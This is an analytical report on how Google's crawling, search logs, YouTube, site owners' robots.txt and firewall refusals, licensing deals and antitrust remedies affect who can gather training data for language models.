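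*SODIUM* (2026) starts from an unfilled table. For each empty cell, the system reads pages on a site, checks whether the value is there, and if not, chooses which links to try next. If a page looks incomplete, the system treats it as needing a browser to load fully. It can also download documents and inspect their pages as images. It stops once it finds the value, so it may leave most of the site unread.

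Using a language model to extract data from every page costs far more than fetching the pages, so this approach is better suited to small collections of valuable facts than to trillions of tokens. A cheaper method is to have the model write extraction rules once for each site, then use ordinary software to apply them to the rest of the site's pages.

Many of these systems also depend on somebody else's search index. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2026) describes a collector that looks for fake shopping sites. It runs a search, fetches and classifies the results, then uses them to choose new search terms. The researchers measured how many different sites it reached, because a collector like this can stagnate when searches keep returning the same pages. Classifier mistakes can also lead to worse search terms in the next round. A company with its own index doesn't have to pay for these searches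 or risk losing access to them, so Google has an advantage in finding obscure sources. But once other developers know where a source is, they can collect from it themselves.

### Collections that developers download or buy

AI developers can get some of the best-known training sources without crawling the web. Wikipedia publishes complete copies of its articles for anyone to download, so Google's crawler gives it no advantage there. A downloaded copy is also easier to clean than millions of web pages with menus around the text. Tables are still awkward to process because they often have merged cells or other tables nested inside them. Wikimedia Enterprise, a service for organisations that use Wikipedia's content in bulk, began supplying tables as structured data in 2025.

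Question-and-answer sites show why the fields in structured data can matter for training. Stack Exchange, which runs the programming site Stack Overflow, has long released its questions and answers as data files. The files record which answer the asker accepted and how users voted, so a corpus builder can keep only the well-rated answers or train a model to prefer them. Someone working from a general crawl would have to extract the same information from the layout of each page and would probably miss some of the questions. Stack Exchange now asks people who download the files to agree not to train language models on them, and it sells access to AI companies, so a licence matters more than a crawler to a developer that wants the whole collection on clear terms.

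Code is also better to download than to crawl. Programmers keep it in repositories, which are folders of files with a record of every change. Anyone can copy a public repository with a single command, with all its files in their original form. A web crawler would have to fetch a separate page for each file and remove the website's buttons and line numbers. Search companies' crawlers therefore give them no special access to public code. Microsoft could have an advantage in private code and usage records because it owns GitHub, the largest host of repositories. That advantage would come from running GitHub and would depend on what its customers allow.

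Some scientific papers can be downloaded in bulk from large open collections, such as PubMed Central's for medicine and biology, but many others are on university and personal websites, often as PDFs. Government reports and technical manuals are similarly scattered. No single organisation can supply all of these documents, so a developer needs a broad crawl to find them. A search company's crawler probably helps most with this kind of material.

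Common Crawl has been a particularly poor source of long PDFs. Until March 2025, it cut off files at 1 mebibyte, about a million bytes. It then raised the limit to 5 mebibytes. A long report with photographs can easily exceed either limit, and a truncated PDF may be unreadable. In one large collection, the PDFs that Common Crawl had truncated held most of the text. A developer can fix this by fetching the files again from their original addresses. The AI company Hugging Face did this for FinePDFs, a corpus it released in 2025, and ended up with about 3 trillion tokens, a fifth of the size of the original FineWeb. Even for PDFs, then, an outsider can get a very large amount of text by using Common Crawl as a list of addresses.

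Crawlers can't reach most books and publishers' archives. A newspaper's old issues may exist only on paper or in a database for subscribers. Google lets people search inside millions of books from major libraries, but it got that text by scanning the books. The scans could be an important advantage if Google were free to train on them. However, permission to show search results from a book doesn't necessarily include permission to train a model on it. Other companies can license archives or scan books themselves, at considerable cost.

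Crawlers can't collect material that doesn't exist yet, so AI developers pay specialists to write it, usually for post-training. A physicist might write a difficult problem, solve it step by step, and mark where a model's attempt went wrong. The US District Court for the District of Columbia cites evidence that Google and its competitors also use human evaluation data in pre-training, along with public and licensed data.

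### Google's Knowledge Graph

Google also collects structured data. Its Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things, has about 5 billion entries and 500 billion connections between them, according to testimony in the US antitrust case. A restaurant's entry might be connected to its street, opening hours and cuisine. Google uses the database to interpret searches and give factual answers.

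The government wanted Google to share the Knowledge Graph with competitors, arguing that Google's scale had helped it get the content. The District Court found that the database does not come directly from user data. Google builds it from many data feeds and other sources, including third parties, and thousands of employees and contractors help process the information. Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, testified that queries and clicks play no particularly meaningful part in building it.

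Web pages are one source, so a better crawl would help to some extent, but the court said the government had not shown how much. The court also considered local business information, much of which comes from the businesses themselves. Witnesses testified that a shop has more reason to send its opening hours to Google than to a smaller search engine, because more customers will see them there. This advantage comes from Google's popularity, and the shop would send the same information even if Googlebot never visited its website.

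The advantage may also be fairly easy to reduce for simple facts such as business hours. Many businesses publish these on their own sites, and a competitor could collect them from the 1.5 million sites that label local business information. Matching Google's processing would be harder. James Allan, a computer scientist who testified in the case, said researchers had often tried and failed to build similar databases for use in search.

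In its December 2025 opinion, the District Court kept this distinction by defining Google's "Web Search Index" to exclude indexes that don't come from crawling the web. A claim about all of Google's data therefore covers more than the pages Googlebot has fetched. The Knowledge Graph is also more clearly useful for looking up facts than for training, because a model learns to write from sentences, and facts such as opening hours go out of date.

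### What clicks are worth

Google's records of searches differ even more from a crawl. One of its main datasets, Glue, records the text of each query, the searcher's location and device type, the results Google showed, and what the person did next, including clicks, time spent on the results page and hovering over links. A related system, Navboost, adds up this behaviour for web results in what one witness called "a giant table".

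Suppose 500 people search for "gear hub slipping" and 300 of them open the same repair guide. Google can infer from the log that the guide is probably a good answer. But search logs contain almost no prose, so to train a model on the guide's explanation of how to fix the hub, Google still has to fetch the page, as any other company would.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Microsoft's records to study how the share of searches that led to a click changed as Bing gathered more data about new queries and reordered its results. Going from 1 past search for a query to 5,000 raised this share by an estimated 6.1 percentage points, or about half a point for each doubling. They estimated that having Google's data would raise Bing's overall click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. In their model, sharing the data left Google's market share unchanged at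 88.9%.

Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. They had to assume that common queries behave like new ones, and clicks are only a rough measure of whether people found what they wanted. Several of them have worked for Microsoft Research, and one has consulted for Google in legal cases.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger effect at a much smaller company. Cliqz, a German search engine, ran an experiment for the study in which it varied how much user data its algorithm could use but kept the algorithm the same. People then rated the results. More data made little difference for popular queries, on which Cliqz was already about as good as Google, but it helped substantially with rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic in the study.

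These findings are compatible because Bing already has data on many queries for which Cliqz had hardly any, so more data would help it less. Google's data would probably help a newcomer more than it would help Microsoft. Better methods can also reduce the need for logs. According to testimony the court cited, Google's RankEmbed, a model that helps rank search results, produces better results than earlier ranking models with a hundredth of the data.

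Neither study measured how clicks affect language model training. Google considered pre-training Gemini on clicks and decided against it, as described earlier. But weak search data can hurt grounding. In testimony published by the US Department of Justice, Michael Schechter of Microsoft gave the example of someone asking Copilot, the company's chatbot, about nearby pizza restaurants. If Bing gets few local searches, Copilot may not learn how to write a good local search query.

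Logs help Google decide where to send its crawler. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says Google receives far more signals than any competitor about which pages may have changed. Microsoft has responded by organising an industry scheme in which websites report their own changes, so a company can get some of the same information without having people use its search engine. A training crawl can do without most of these signals, because a page such as a repair guide is about as useful for training a month later.

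### YouTube

YouTube is more likely than search logs to provide a lasting advantage. Its videos include lectures, interviews and demonstrations, and developers can transcribe the speech or train models directly on the pictures and sound. Some of this knowledge may not be written down anywhere. For example, a mechanic who has never published an article might have filmed the repair of an old gear hub and explained each step.

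Google has confirmed that it trains models on some YouTube videos. YouTube's terms forbid most automated downloading, so Google can legally refuse its competitors access to the collection as a whole. Competitors may still get part of it. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos for training. Developers can also license videos from their creators, although buying rights from millions of them would be slow and expensive. Google's advantage depends on how well it can enforce YouTube's terms and how much the videos add to publicly available text. A larger web crawl would do little to change either.

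## Which crawlers websites admit

Google can keep competitors' crawlers out of YouTube because it owns the site. Most other websites belong to people who don't train models and who decide which companies' crawlers to admit. They block the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl much more often than they block Googlebot. But many tell Google not to train Gemini on the pages that Googlebot fetches, so Google has a smaller advantage in the pages it may train on than in the pages it can crawl.

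### Requests and enforced blocks

A site owner can block a crawler or use robots.txt to ask it to stay away. A group of rules in that file can name one crawler or, with an asterisk, cover all of them. If a group names a crawler, that crawler follows it instead of the general group. An owner can therefore ask every crawler except Googlebot and Bingbot to stay away.

A website owner who wants to stop a crawler needs a firewall that inspects each request before it reaches the site. The firewall identifies the crawler, usually by the name it gives and its network address, and blocks the request. This works on crawlers that ignore robots.txt, but it can fail if a crawler gives a false name and uses an address that nobody has linked to its operator.

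A site's robots.txt and its firewall can contradict each other. Lee, in *Say it once*, a post for Cloudflare, describes sites that refuse a crawler in robots.txt but let it through the firewall, and says some crawlers treat the mismatch as a reason to ignore the refusal. Firewalls also make refusals hard to count. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) sampled 600 start-ups' websites, and seven of them returned an error when the researchers' program requested robots.txt, possibly because a firewall had blocked it. The robots.txt standard lets crawlers treat such an error as permission to crawl the whole site, so a survey that follows the standard will count some closed sites as open.

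### How many sites refuse each crawler

Few sites had rules about AI before August 2023, when OpenAI announced GPTBot. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) tracked how these rules changed on 14,000 domains that had supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and another open corpus. Within about a year, robots.txt rules had closed off at least 5% of all the text in C4, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. The sites that refused were therefore much more valuable to corpus builders than one would guess from their number.

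Two studies give rates for particular crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers the million most popular websites in August and September of that year. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) covers far fewer websites and gives numbers of domains.

| Crawler or setting | Share of the top million sites refusing it completely | Domains refusing it in the smaller study |
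|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 10.6% | 43 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 9.1% | 34 |
| Google-Extended | 8.9% | 19 |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | not given | 37 |
| Googlebot | 4.0% | not given |
| Bingbot (Microsoft) | not given | 5 |

In the smaller study, CCBot had 86% as many refusals as GPTBot. If the same ratio holds among the top million sites, about 9% of them refuse CCBot, though this is a rough guess. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) also ranks CCBot and GPTBot as the crawlers that sites refuse most often.

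Many sites that refuse Googlebot probably refuse every crawler, perhaps because they are private or unfinished. If every site that refuses Googlebot also refuses GPTBot, about 6.6% of the top million sites admit Google's crawler but not OpenAI's. That is far below the fifth of all pages assumed in the earlier worked example on refusals, although the share of pages may differ from the share of sites because large sites have more pages than small ones.

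Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, gives a much higher figure. It says nearly 40% of 11,100 sites effectively refuse AI crawlers, 12.7% by name and another 27.2% through a rule for all bots. If the second group refused every bot, more than a quarter of the web would be missing from Google, which is hard to reconcile with the 4% in the larger study. Some of these sites may refuse all bots but make exceptions for named search engines, or Zyte may have counted partial refusals. Its figure for GPTBot, 8.4%, is close to the larger study's.

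Publishers refuse AI crawlers more often than other sites do. In the top million, more than 14% of news and entertainment sites refused GPTBot, compared with 9% of education sites and 4% of shopping sites. *The AI Crawler Block Index*, a survey by HasData, another scraping company, covered 9,746 popular domains and 1,148 news publishers in July 2026. It found that 15% of the whole sample refused at least one AI crawler and that publishers did so five times as often as other sites. These figures imply rates of roughly 53% for news publishers and 11% for other sites.

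*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites with those of sites known for misinformation, from September 2023 to May 2025. The share of reputable sites refusing at least one AI crawler rose from 23% to nearly 60%, while only about 9% of the misinformation sites refused any. A company that starts crawling now and respects robots.txt will therefore collect a worse mixture of news than one that started in early 2023, unless it filters carefully or pays for the better sources.

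### Enforced blocks and the cost of refusing

Site owners who enforce their refusals favour search engines even more strongly. Palmieri and Hufnagel studied customers of AI Crawl Control, Cloudflare's blocking tool, between July 2025 and January 2026. They found that nearly seven times as many sites blocked crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot as blocked Googlebot and Bingbot. This is good evidence that owners who want to control AI crawlers treat them differently from search crawlers. The ratio doesn't show how common blocking is, since it would be the same if 7% of sites blocked GPTBot and 1% blocked Googlebot, or if 70% and 10% did. Customers of a blocking tool are also probably more inclined to block crawlers than most site owners.

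Site owners rarely block Microsoft's crawler, Bingbot, even though Microsoft has a small share of searches, so a search engine doesn't need Google's dominance to be admitted. Site owners also seem to admit AI companies' search crawlers. Among the start-ups' websites, 102 of 569 had rules that named an AI crawler, but only three blocked any of the search crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. Start-ups want people to find them, so they may admit these crawlers more readily than publishers do.

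Blocking AI crawlers may also reduce a site's traffic more than its owner expects. PPC Land describes research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School which found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers in robots.txt. The drop appeared in data on people's browsing, so it wasn't just due to fewer bot visits. If this holds for other sites, the argument that owners lose little by refusing every crawler but Google's is somewhat too simple, and some publishers may let AI crawlers back in.

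### What Google-Extended covers

Google-Extended controls how Google uses pages, not whether Googlebot fetches them. Google says that blocking it does not lower a site's ranking in Google Search.

The setting leaves out three things that owners often want:

- It does not stop Google from using pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers in Google Search. Google introduced a separate opt-out for those in June 2026, as Southern (2026), in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*, reported, but did not yet give sites the click data they would need to decide whether to use it.
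- It does not let owners refuse training but keep grounding. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out that a publisher who keeps its articles out of Gemini's training also gives up the chance for the Gemini app to cite them.
- It does not bind Google's search division, which can train its own versions of Gemini on the pages.

Even so, Google-Extended removes much of Google's advantage if Google respects it. Among the top million sites, 10.6% refused GPTBot and 8.9% refused Google-Extended. If almost all the sites that refused Google-Extended also refused GPTBot, only about 1.7% of sites let Google train on their pages while refusing OpenAI. In the smaller study, however, at least 24 of the 43 domains that refused GPTBot had no rule against Google-Extended, which left their pages open to Gemini. Their owners may have trusted Google more,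 wanted to appear in Gemini, or not known about the setting.

### The 80 billion tokens that Google removed

The best public evidence on how Google applies these refusals comes from Eli Collins, a vice-president at the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, who testified in May 2025 in the US government's antitrust case over search. In an exchange reported in Bloomberg's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*, a government lawyer showed him an internal document from August 2024. It recorded that Google had removed 80 billion of its initial 160 billion tokens because publishers had opted out of AI training. Judge Amit Mehta asked whether opt-outs had really removed half, and Collins confirmed it.

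Aguilar also asked whether the search division, once it had the Gemini model, could train it on the material that publishers had withheld. "Correct — for use in search," Collins replied. The opt-out covers DeepMind's work but not the work of other parts of the company.

The 160 billion tokens don't show that half the web has opted out of training Gemini, because they are a small amount of text and may not represent the web as a whole. They equal about 1% of the original FineWeb. At 1,000 tokens a page, they would come from 160 million pages, less than a thousandth of the hundreds of billions in Google's index. The report of the testimony doesn't say how Google chose the tokens. A set assembled for search features might draw heavily on news and reference sites, which refuse most often.

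The figure shows that opt-outs can remove a large share of the text Google wanted. Google evidently applied them, since the document gives the number of tokens removed, so Google-Extended appears to have a real effect on the base Gemini models. Google clearly keeps its privileged access in search, because it can train search products on pages from sites that have opted out, while competitors cannot train on pages from sites that refuse their crawlers. Google's search products compete with ChatGPT and Perplexity to answer people's questions, so this access has some value even if none of the extra text reaches the main Gemini models.

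The same document listed YouTube videos and records of people's search sessions as other data that could improve Google's models. Aguilar also presented a comment in which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wondered how much a model would improve if it were trained on search data, including rankings. Collins said he wasn't aware that Google had built such a model.

### Cloudflare's changes in 2026

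Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI training with a single request, so a firewall can't block one use without blocking the other. For this reason, Cloudflare's option to block AI bots didn't apply to mixed-use crawlers until September 2026. Before then, a customer who turned it on blocked GPTBot and ClaudeBot but still admitted Googlebot, and Google could train on the pages unless the customer also disallowed Google-Extended.

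In July, Cloudflare announced that it would end this exemption. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, 2026) divided crawling into search, training and "agent" visits, in which software fetches a page for a person. From 15 September, a crawler that did more than one of these would have to satisfy the strictest rule that applied to it. Any site that blocked training would have blocked Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot completely, and lost its place in their search results, unless the owner changed the settings first. Cloudflare hoped this would push Google, Microsoft and Apple to run separate crawlers.

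Cloudflare softened the plan in August by adding a setting that disallows training without blocking search. With this setting, Cloudflare writes a refusal of training into the site's robots.txt and goes on admitting mixed-use crawlers whose owners meet four conditions. As Lee sets them out, the owner must:

1. obey a refusal of training in robots.txt;
2. let sites opt out of AI summaries;
3. show sites which of their pages it made available for training, along with figures for search;
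4. show publicly that refusing training does not harm a site's ordinary search results.

The final version came on 15 September. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) lists the four choices site owners now have for training crawlers.

| Setting | Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot | Training-only crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
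| Disallow AI Training | Admitted for search, with a request not to train | Blocked |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked | Blocked |

About 17% of Cloudflare's sites refuse crawling for AI training, while fewer than 1% refuse it for search. Cloudflare's network serves more than a fifth of the web, so the sites that refuse training make up about 3.5% of the web. Cloudflare converted the existing refusals to its "disallow" setting, so Googlebot keeps its access to most of these sites and its coverage should not fall much.

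Cloudflare also became less strict with new customers. Under the August plan, new sites that say they earn money from ads start with training disallowed, and other new sites start with no refusals. New sites may therefore be easier for training crawlers to reach than they were under the default block Cloudflare introduced in July 2025.

### What the new setting leaves to trust

Under "disallow", Cloudflare blocks OpenAI's training crawler but relies on Google to keep its promise not to train on the pages Googlebot collects. A site owner can see in the server logs that Googlebot fetched a page, but not whether the page was later added to a training corpus. Cloudflare's third condition is meant to help with this, but it relies on the companies to report their own conduct.

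The change still narrows Google's advantage in training. A site that had blocked AI bots but never refused Google-Extended used to leave its pages available for training Gemini. Cloudflare now publishes that refusal for the owner. If Google obeys it, neither Google nor OpenAI can use a new crawl of the site to train its main models, although the limits Collins described would still apply.

*Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reported that when the setting launched, Google and Apple already honoured refusals of AI training, but Microsoft's Bing did not yet support them in robots.txt. Microsoft plans to start honouring them on 1 February 2027. Until then, a site that relies only on the new setting admits Bingbot without effectively refusing training. Microsoft currently accepts an older page-level tag, NoArchive, as a refusal of training,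 but will stop doing so on 1 March 2027.

When Cloudflare made blocking easier in July 2025, an article in Tech Policy Press objected that one company was becoming the arbiter of what information flows across the internet, and said this raised serious competition concerns. The September settings lend some support to that objection, because Cloudflare can open or close millions of sites to crawlers by changing its defaults. Cloudflare (2025) said that 3.8 million domains were already using its ready-made robots.txt to refuse training.

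### One refusal for every company

Part of Google's advantage comes from site owners who block GPTBot by name but don't think to block Google-Extended. A proposal from Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, could change that by letting a site write a robots.txt rule for AI training in general instead of for a particular crawler. The rule can cover the whole site or only some pages. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said on 30 October 2026 that they would support the proposal. Kelley said that Anthropic had begun work on it too, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*.

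Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* that Google plans to treat the new rule as a refusal of Google-Extended unless the site has set Google-Extended separately. For Google, the rule therefore covers grounding in Gemini as well as training. Microsoft is keeping the two separate. In *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, Schwartz gives the example of a publisher that keeps its articles out of training but lets Copilot cite them. Publishers may be more reluctant to apply the rule to Google and may make an exception for Google-Extended, which would restore some of Google's advantage.

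None of these companies honours the rule yet, and no existing robots.txt file contains it. A site that already refuses GPTBot, or all crawlers, has to add a new group of rules before the shared refusal applies. The rule limits how companies use pages but doesn't stop crawlers from fetching them, so owners who want to reduce the load on their servers still need to refuse each crawler separately.

### Older copies and Common Crawl

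When a site refuses a company's crawler, the company can sometimes get the site's text from a copy someone made earlier. Common Crawl's archive, for example, includes many pages from sites that have since refused its crawler. Text that *Consent in Crisis* counted as newly restricted is still in C4, which anyone can download.

Suppose a newspaper published 100 articles a day from the start of 2008 and refused all AI crawlers from September 2023. By the end of November 2026, it would have about 570,000 articles from before the refusal and 120,000 from after it. A company with a complete copy from August 2023 would be missing only 17% of the articles, and that share would not reach half until 2039. The old copy is nearly as good as a current one for teaching a model to write or teaching it about history, but it is useless for teaching it about anything that happened after August 2023.

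However, newcomers are unlikely to have a complete copy. Common Crawl takes only a selection of each site's pages, so its archive might hold a modest part of the 570,000. Combining many monthly releases would help, but CCBot has now lost access to many of the same sites as GPTBot, so newer releases can't fill in what the older ones missed from those sites.

The old copies could also become harder to use. Some publishers have asked Common Crawl to delete their articles. The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that articles remained in the archive after Common Crawl had told publishers it was removing them. Common Crawl denied misleading anyone. If it does delete the articles, companies that made private copies will keep material that newcomers can no longer download.

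### Paying for access

The discussion site Reddit is an example of how a licence can replace an open crawl. In its February 2024 stock-market filing, Reddit disclosed data licences worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. Reuters reported that Google was paying about $60 million a year under one of them. OpenAI signed an agreement with Reddit that May. Both companies receive posts in structured form through Reddit's data interface.

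Reddit then closed its site to crawlers whose owners had no agreement with it. In July 2024, 404 Media reported that Google was the only major search engine still showing new Reddit results. Microsoft's crawler had lost access even though it served a search engine, and Google had to pay for Reddit's data like everyone else. A site that people visit directly can apparently bargain with Google in a way most publishers can't.

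Other reported prices are similar. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp, the Journal's owner, was worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. The deal covers both old and new articles. In 2025, the Journal reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year for uses that include training. At these prices, a company that wanted Reddit, News Corp and The New York Times would pay about $130 million a year, and would still need to deal with the thousands of smaller publishers that also refuse crawlers.

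A licence can also close a site to every AI crawler except the buyer's. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found news outlets that refused all the popular AI crawlers except the one whose owner had paid. But Reddit licensed its data to both Google and OpenAI, so large deals need not be exclusive.

Cloudflare once hoped to make small payments routine by charging crawlers for each page. In July 2026, it moved towards a scheme that pays publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer, with the search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com as early partners, according to The Next Web (2026). The scheme may help publishers, but it covers content used to ground AI answers and doesn't make it easier for developers to buy training text.

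### Crawling that ignores refusals

A company can also crawl pages that a website has asked it not to. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) tested AI crawlers on the researchers' own servers and found that most AI companies obeyed robots.txt, but some crawlers, including Meta's, did not. It also found that the blocking services then available missed some crawlers and couldn't prevent Google or Meta from training on a site's content.

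Several lawsuits concern crawlers accused of collecting data without a website's permission. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after the company said it had stopped them. Anthropic disputed this. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three data-scraping companies, alleging that they had collected Reddit posts from Google's search results. If that is true, companies without their own access to Reddit could get its posts through Google.

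The legal force of robots.txt looks weak in the United States. Ziff Davis, which publishes sites such as CNET, sued OpenAI in 2025, arguing in part that crawling against its robots.txt broke the law against bypassing technical protections. A federal judge rejected that claim in December 2025, reasoning that the file doesn't control access and comparing it to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. A publisher that actually blocked crawlers would probably have a better argument. Ziff Davis's copyright claims are separate, like those in The New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft, because a court can find that training infringed copyright whatever robots.txt said.

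Unlawful collection can be very expensive. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That case was about books, not crawled pages, but a start-up thinking of crawling websites that refuse it would have to allow for a similar risk, and a settlement that a large company could survive might bankrupt it.

### Whether refusals protect early crawlers

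When websites refuse crawlers, they can protect a company that crawled early, because newcomers can't collect what it already has. Google was well placed to benefit, since by 2023 it had been crawling the web for more than two decades. But OpenAI had also been training on web text for years, and Microsoft had been running Bing since 2009. Companies that started later are most clearly at a disadvantage, though they can make up some of the difference with Common Crawl.

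The benefit of crawling early also depends on whether the company kept the pages, and the web collection Google uses for Gemini seems to consist mainly of recent pages.

Google may not be free to use its old copies either. If it applies a site's current Google-Extended setting whenever it builds a corpus, a newspaper that opts out today also withdraws the articles that Googlebot fetched in 2015. Collins's testimony about the 80 billion tokens is consistent with this, because Google had evidently collected the text before removing it. A competitor that kept its 2015 copies and applied refusals only to future crawls could train on articles that Google had excluded.

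## What courts and regulators have ordered

None of the main decisions on Google's search business requires it to hand over the pages it has crawled. A US court has ordered Google to give competitors some data on what people search for and a list of the addresses in its search index, which may help them find more pages. The CMA, the UK's competition regulator, has ordered Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI products, which may reduce the number of pages that only Google can train on. The EU and Brazil are looking into publishers' complaints about Google. Some researchers want a public index that anyone could build on.

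### The US search case

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks billions of dollars to make it their default search engine.

In his remedies opinion in *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) found that Google's contracts covered about half of all US searches. Crawling was not part of the offence, but this coverage gave Google more of the search data that helps it choose which pages to fetch, and kept that data from its competitors.

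Mehta wanted Google to share some of what it had gained through its illegal conduct. But he also thought Google owed much of its success to good engineering, and that a remedy should reflect how much that conduct had contributed to the monopoly. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he narrowed the data it would have to share.

Search engines and AI companies can both receive this data. The US District Court for the District of Columbia reasoned that chatbots compete with search engines to answer questions, and that Google should not be able to extend its dominance from search to AI.

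### A list of addresses without the pages

Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered on 5 December, Google must give each approved competitor the following information about every page in its web search index:

- an identifying number, with a note of which pages Google considers duplicates;
- the page's address;
- the times when Google first saw the address and last crawled it;
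- a spam score;
- a flag for the type of device.

A competitor might learn the address of the guide to repairing an old gear hub. It might also learn that Google first saw the page in 2014 and fetched it last week, and that the page is probably not spam. It would not get any of the guide's text, so it would have to fetch the page itself, and the address would be of little use if the site blocked its crawler.

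Google can charge only the marginal cost of supplying one more copy of the data, so the list should be cheap, but crawling every page on it would not be. If the index has 200 billion pages, the low end of Google's "hundreds of billions", a crawler at Common Crawl's pace of about 2.1 billion pages a month would need nearly eight years.

The list will also go out of date. Google must supply it within 30 days of a competitor's certification, but the judgment sets no schedule for updates, so the competitor gets a one-time snapshot. If 97% of pages survive every two months, as in the earlier worked example, about a sixth of the addresses would no longer work after a year, and two thirds would no longer work after six years, when the judgment expires. The snapshot would also lack any pages published since it was taken.

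Alissa Cooper, who heads the Knight-Georgetown Institute, raises a more basic objection, that Google's scale matters most in deciding what to crawl and a list of addresses does little to help with this. Ostendorff's study of Common Crawl supports her. He estimated that one release was missing 58 million good pages, all at addresses that Common Crawl's crawler had already found but not fetched. The spam scores and crawl times would help a competitor only a little in choosing between addresses. They would help more if Google supplied them regularly, because the competitor could then see which pages Google kept going back to.

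### Search data and who can use it

The search data may be a better answer to Cooper's objection, because clicks could show a competitor which obscure pages people find useful. Google must share the user data behind Glue, its record of queries and clicks, and RankEmbed, one of its ranking models. The court will decide how many times Google must share it, with a minimum of two. Rare searches are the most likely to lead to obscure pages, but they are also more likely to identify the person who typed them, so the privacy safeguards Google must apply before sharing the data may remove the rarest ones.

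To qualify, a competitor has to meet security standards, pose no risk to US national security, and show that it plans to compete with Google in search or search advertising. According to Courthouse News, Justice Department lawyer David Dahlquist urged Mehta not to put too many limits on who could qualify. Mehta nevertheless accepted Google's proposal to make competitors requalify every year. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to requalify easily. A university building a training corpus probably would not qualify.

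Competitors may use the data only to serve people through a search engine, search advertising or an AI product. These terms don't mention training. OpenAI could argue that using the addresses to plan a training crawl for ChatGPT is part of serving its users, but Google might disagree. Competitors also need permission to share or sell the data, so they couldn't simply add the addresses to Common Crawl's public files.

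Google must also supply search results to approved competitors for five years. In the first year, a competitor can use them for up to 40% of its US queries, and the limit then falls to encourage it to develop its own search engine. The results could help a chatbot ground its answers in web sources, but they could not help much with training. The queries must come from people in the United States, not from software, and Google can prohibit competitors from scraping the results.

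The US remedies therefore make it cheaper for competitors to find the pages Google has. Competitors must still pay to fetch those pages and must get permission from sites that refuse their crawlers.

### Why the US court refused an opt-out for publishers

The government also wanted Google to give publishers more choice over how it used their content, including the right to refuse AI training. Mehta declined to order this, although Eli Collins had testified in the case that Google's search division could train on content from publishers that had opted out. Mehta wrote that the proposal "bears no relationship to Google's unlawful acts" and was too regulatory.

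In a US monopoly case, a court can stop the illegal conduct, take away what the company gained from it, and try to prevent it from happening again. Google broke the law by using contracts to lock in its search engine as the default on phones and browsers. Publishers were not parties to those contracts, and Google would have crawled their sites without them.

Publishers could reasonably reply that the contracts protected the monopoly that now makes it hard for them to refuse Googlebot. But that connection is indirect, and Mehta wanted remedies that matched the offence. He did not decide whether Google's access to publishers' pages was fair or whether it gave Google an advantage in AI.

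### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly ruling itself. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". If Google wins, it will no longer have to share the data.

The federal government and the states are defending the ruling but want stronger remedies. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that they object to Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports the states' argument that, without a ban on default payments, Google can use the gains from its illegal conduct to buy future default positions. Banning the payments would affect crawling only indirectly,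 by sending more searches to competitors and giving them more data about which pages people want.

The appeals were still undecided in early December 2026. The Justice Department and Google had jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The two sides also disagree about how to carry out the existing order, and Google has accused the government of seeking measures that go further than Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

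### The UK's publisher requirement

The CMA was applying a different kind of law from Mehta, so it could do what he would not. A 2024 act lets it set rules for a company with entrenched market power without first proving that the company did anything illegal. The CMA decided in October 2025 that Google had such power in search.

The CMA had found that publishers could not realistically refuse Googlebot. In data from 13 news publishers, Google supplied 37% of online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. Publishers could already keep their pages out of Google's AI answers by removing the short descriptions that appear in its search results, but they were likely to lose many visitors by doing so. In research published in 2019, Google found that showing less detail about publishers' pages reduced their traffic by 45%.

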